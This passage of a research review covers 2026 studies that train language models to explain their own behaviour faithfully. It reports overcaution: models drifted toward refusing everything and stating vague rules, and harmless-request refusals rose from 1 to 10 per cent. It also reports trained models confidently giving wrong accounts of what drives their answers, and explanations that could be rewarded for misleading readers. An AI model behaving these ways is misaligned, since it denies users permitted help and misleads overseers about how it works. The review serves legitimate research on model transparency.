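In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to explain how its answer would change if a cue were removed. They took the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and added a penalty that grew as the trained model's answer probabilities moved away from the original ones. They measured how much the model's behaviour still changed, and checked its explanations against the behaviour of both the original and trained versions.

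The trained model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, and its explanations changed to match. Where the original and trained models called for different explanations, the trained model described its own current behaviour 79 per cent of the time on questions with hints, 82 per cent on moral stories from Reddit, and 63 per cent on requests it might refuse. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues also report ruling out that the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier for any outside model to explain. Testing the explanations against both models gives stronger evidence than a higher score on the trained model alone.

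### Training the explanation or the behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model's explanations and its behaviour in separate experiments. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and it replied with a short rule. A jury of language models then scored whether its response to an actual request of that type complied with the rule. Explanation training used this score to change the rules, while behaviour training used it to change the responses. A penalty limited changes to whichever of the two was supposed to stay the same.

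Another language model, Google's Gemini, then predicted whether the trained model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. Pres and colleagues calculated

normalised gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

In a second test, Gemini used the rule to write requests that the model should refuse, and the researchers counted how many the model refused.

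| Training | Normalised gain | Predicted refusals that came true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36 |
| Explanation | 0.81 | 92 |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62 |
| Both | 0.66 | 91 |

Explanation training did best on both measures, which suggests that a model can become much more predictable mainly by describing itself better. The study did not fully separate better self-description from changed behavior, because harmful requests also succeeded somewhat less often afterward.

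Behaviour training raised the share of correct predictions in the second test from 36 to 62 per cent while leaving the rules mostly unchanged. Part of that rise may have come from the model refusing more readily, since its refusals of harmless everyday requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A comparison model trained on judgements of its responses, without reference to any rule, scored slightly above 62 per cent, so the rise gives little reason to think the rules had become more informative. Behaviour training also reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 per cent.

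The normalised gain also has a limitation, because it can stay the same when a model becomes much easier to predict. If accuracy rose from 60 to 90 per cent without the rule and from 80 to 95 per cent with it, the normalised gain would be 0.5 both before and after.

Pres and colleagues also had to block a version of the always-yes program, because a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. They penalised refusals that the rule did not call for and continued ordinary training alongside. The model also often drifted towards vague rules, saying that it would "be safe" in every situation. They acknowledge that their training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. That would be a drawback of making a model easier to explain, and it might not show up on a general test of knowledge, where scores stayed within about 2 points.

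### Explaining mistakes found in real conversations

Planted cues give the model something obvious to mention. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in real conversations, where nobody knows the cause in advance. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers, giving their range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

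An automated investigator carried out thousands of such experiments, and Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the resulting explanations of their own behaviour. Five language models, acting as simulators, then read a conversation, with or without the trained model's explanation, and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, while the untrained models' explanations had helped neither. Training had taught the models to name specific causes confidently, but those causes were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict a good deal from the conversation, so a wrong explanation could turn more of their correct predictions into errors.

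Changes in the models' answers cannot explain the weak simulators' gain, because the correct predictions came from experiments on the original models. Training did improve predictions of the original models, but only for some readers. If the study had used only a weak simulator, training would have looked successful. Using such a simulator as the reward could keep reinforcing explanations that mislead better-informed readers. All five simulators were language models, so it is unknown where people would fall on the scale from weak to strong simulators.

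Karvonen and colleagues caution that their test may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can be right and still not address the particular edit. When they looked only at behaviour with a single clear trigger, the trained models named that trigger more often than they had before training. But the same automated process produced both the training data and the test cases, so they treat this result as preliminary. Hase and Potts found large gains with cues but small gains with related questions, which Karvonen and colleagues read as a sign that cue experiments can overstate how well such training works in general.

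In a related experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour, with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty did not improve its predictions, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to report on itself with very little change in its other behaviour. This would make before-and-after comparisons much easier to interpret.

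Training can also include data from people. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards explanations according to the predictions of a simulator trained on about 21,000 human decisions. The simulator predicts what people will decide after reading a text and its explanation, so the reward doesn't measure whether they could predict a model's output.

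### Are more consistent answers a success?

Where the control improved, Hase and Potts still count the result as a benefit, because the model's answers had become more consistent. There is a good case for this, since a lending program that treats similar applicants alike is fairer, and clerks can tell applicants more reliably what to expect even if they never read the program's reasoning.

As with any simplification, however, users' better predictions are not evidence that they understand how the program decides. They may still be unable to say which of an applicant's circumstances mattered. Greater consistency can also be a fault. If an applicant's debts should count against her, the program's answer should change when the debts are removed.

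It is also uncertain whether the control measured consistency, since it would improve too if the model's answers moved towards the simulator's own. A version of the no-information baseline in which the simulator sees only the altered question could help separate the two explanations. If this baseline improved as much as the control, the model's answers would probably have moved towards the simulator's. If it did not improve, the model's answers to the two questions would have become more closely related, as Hase and Potts suggest.
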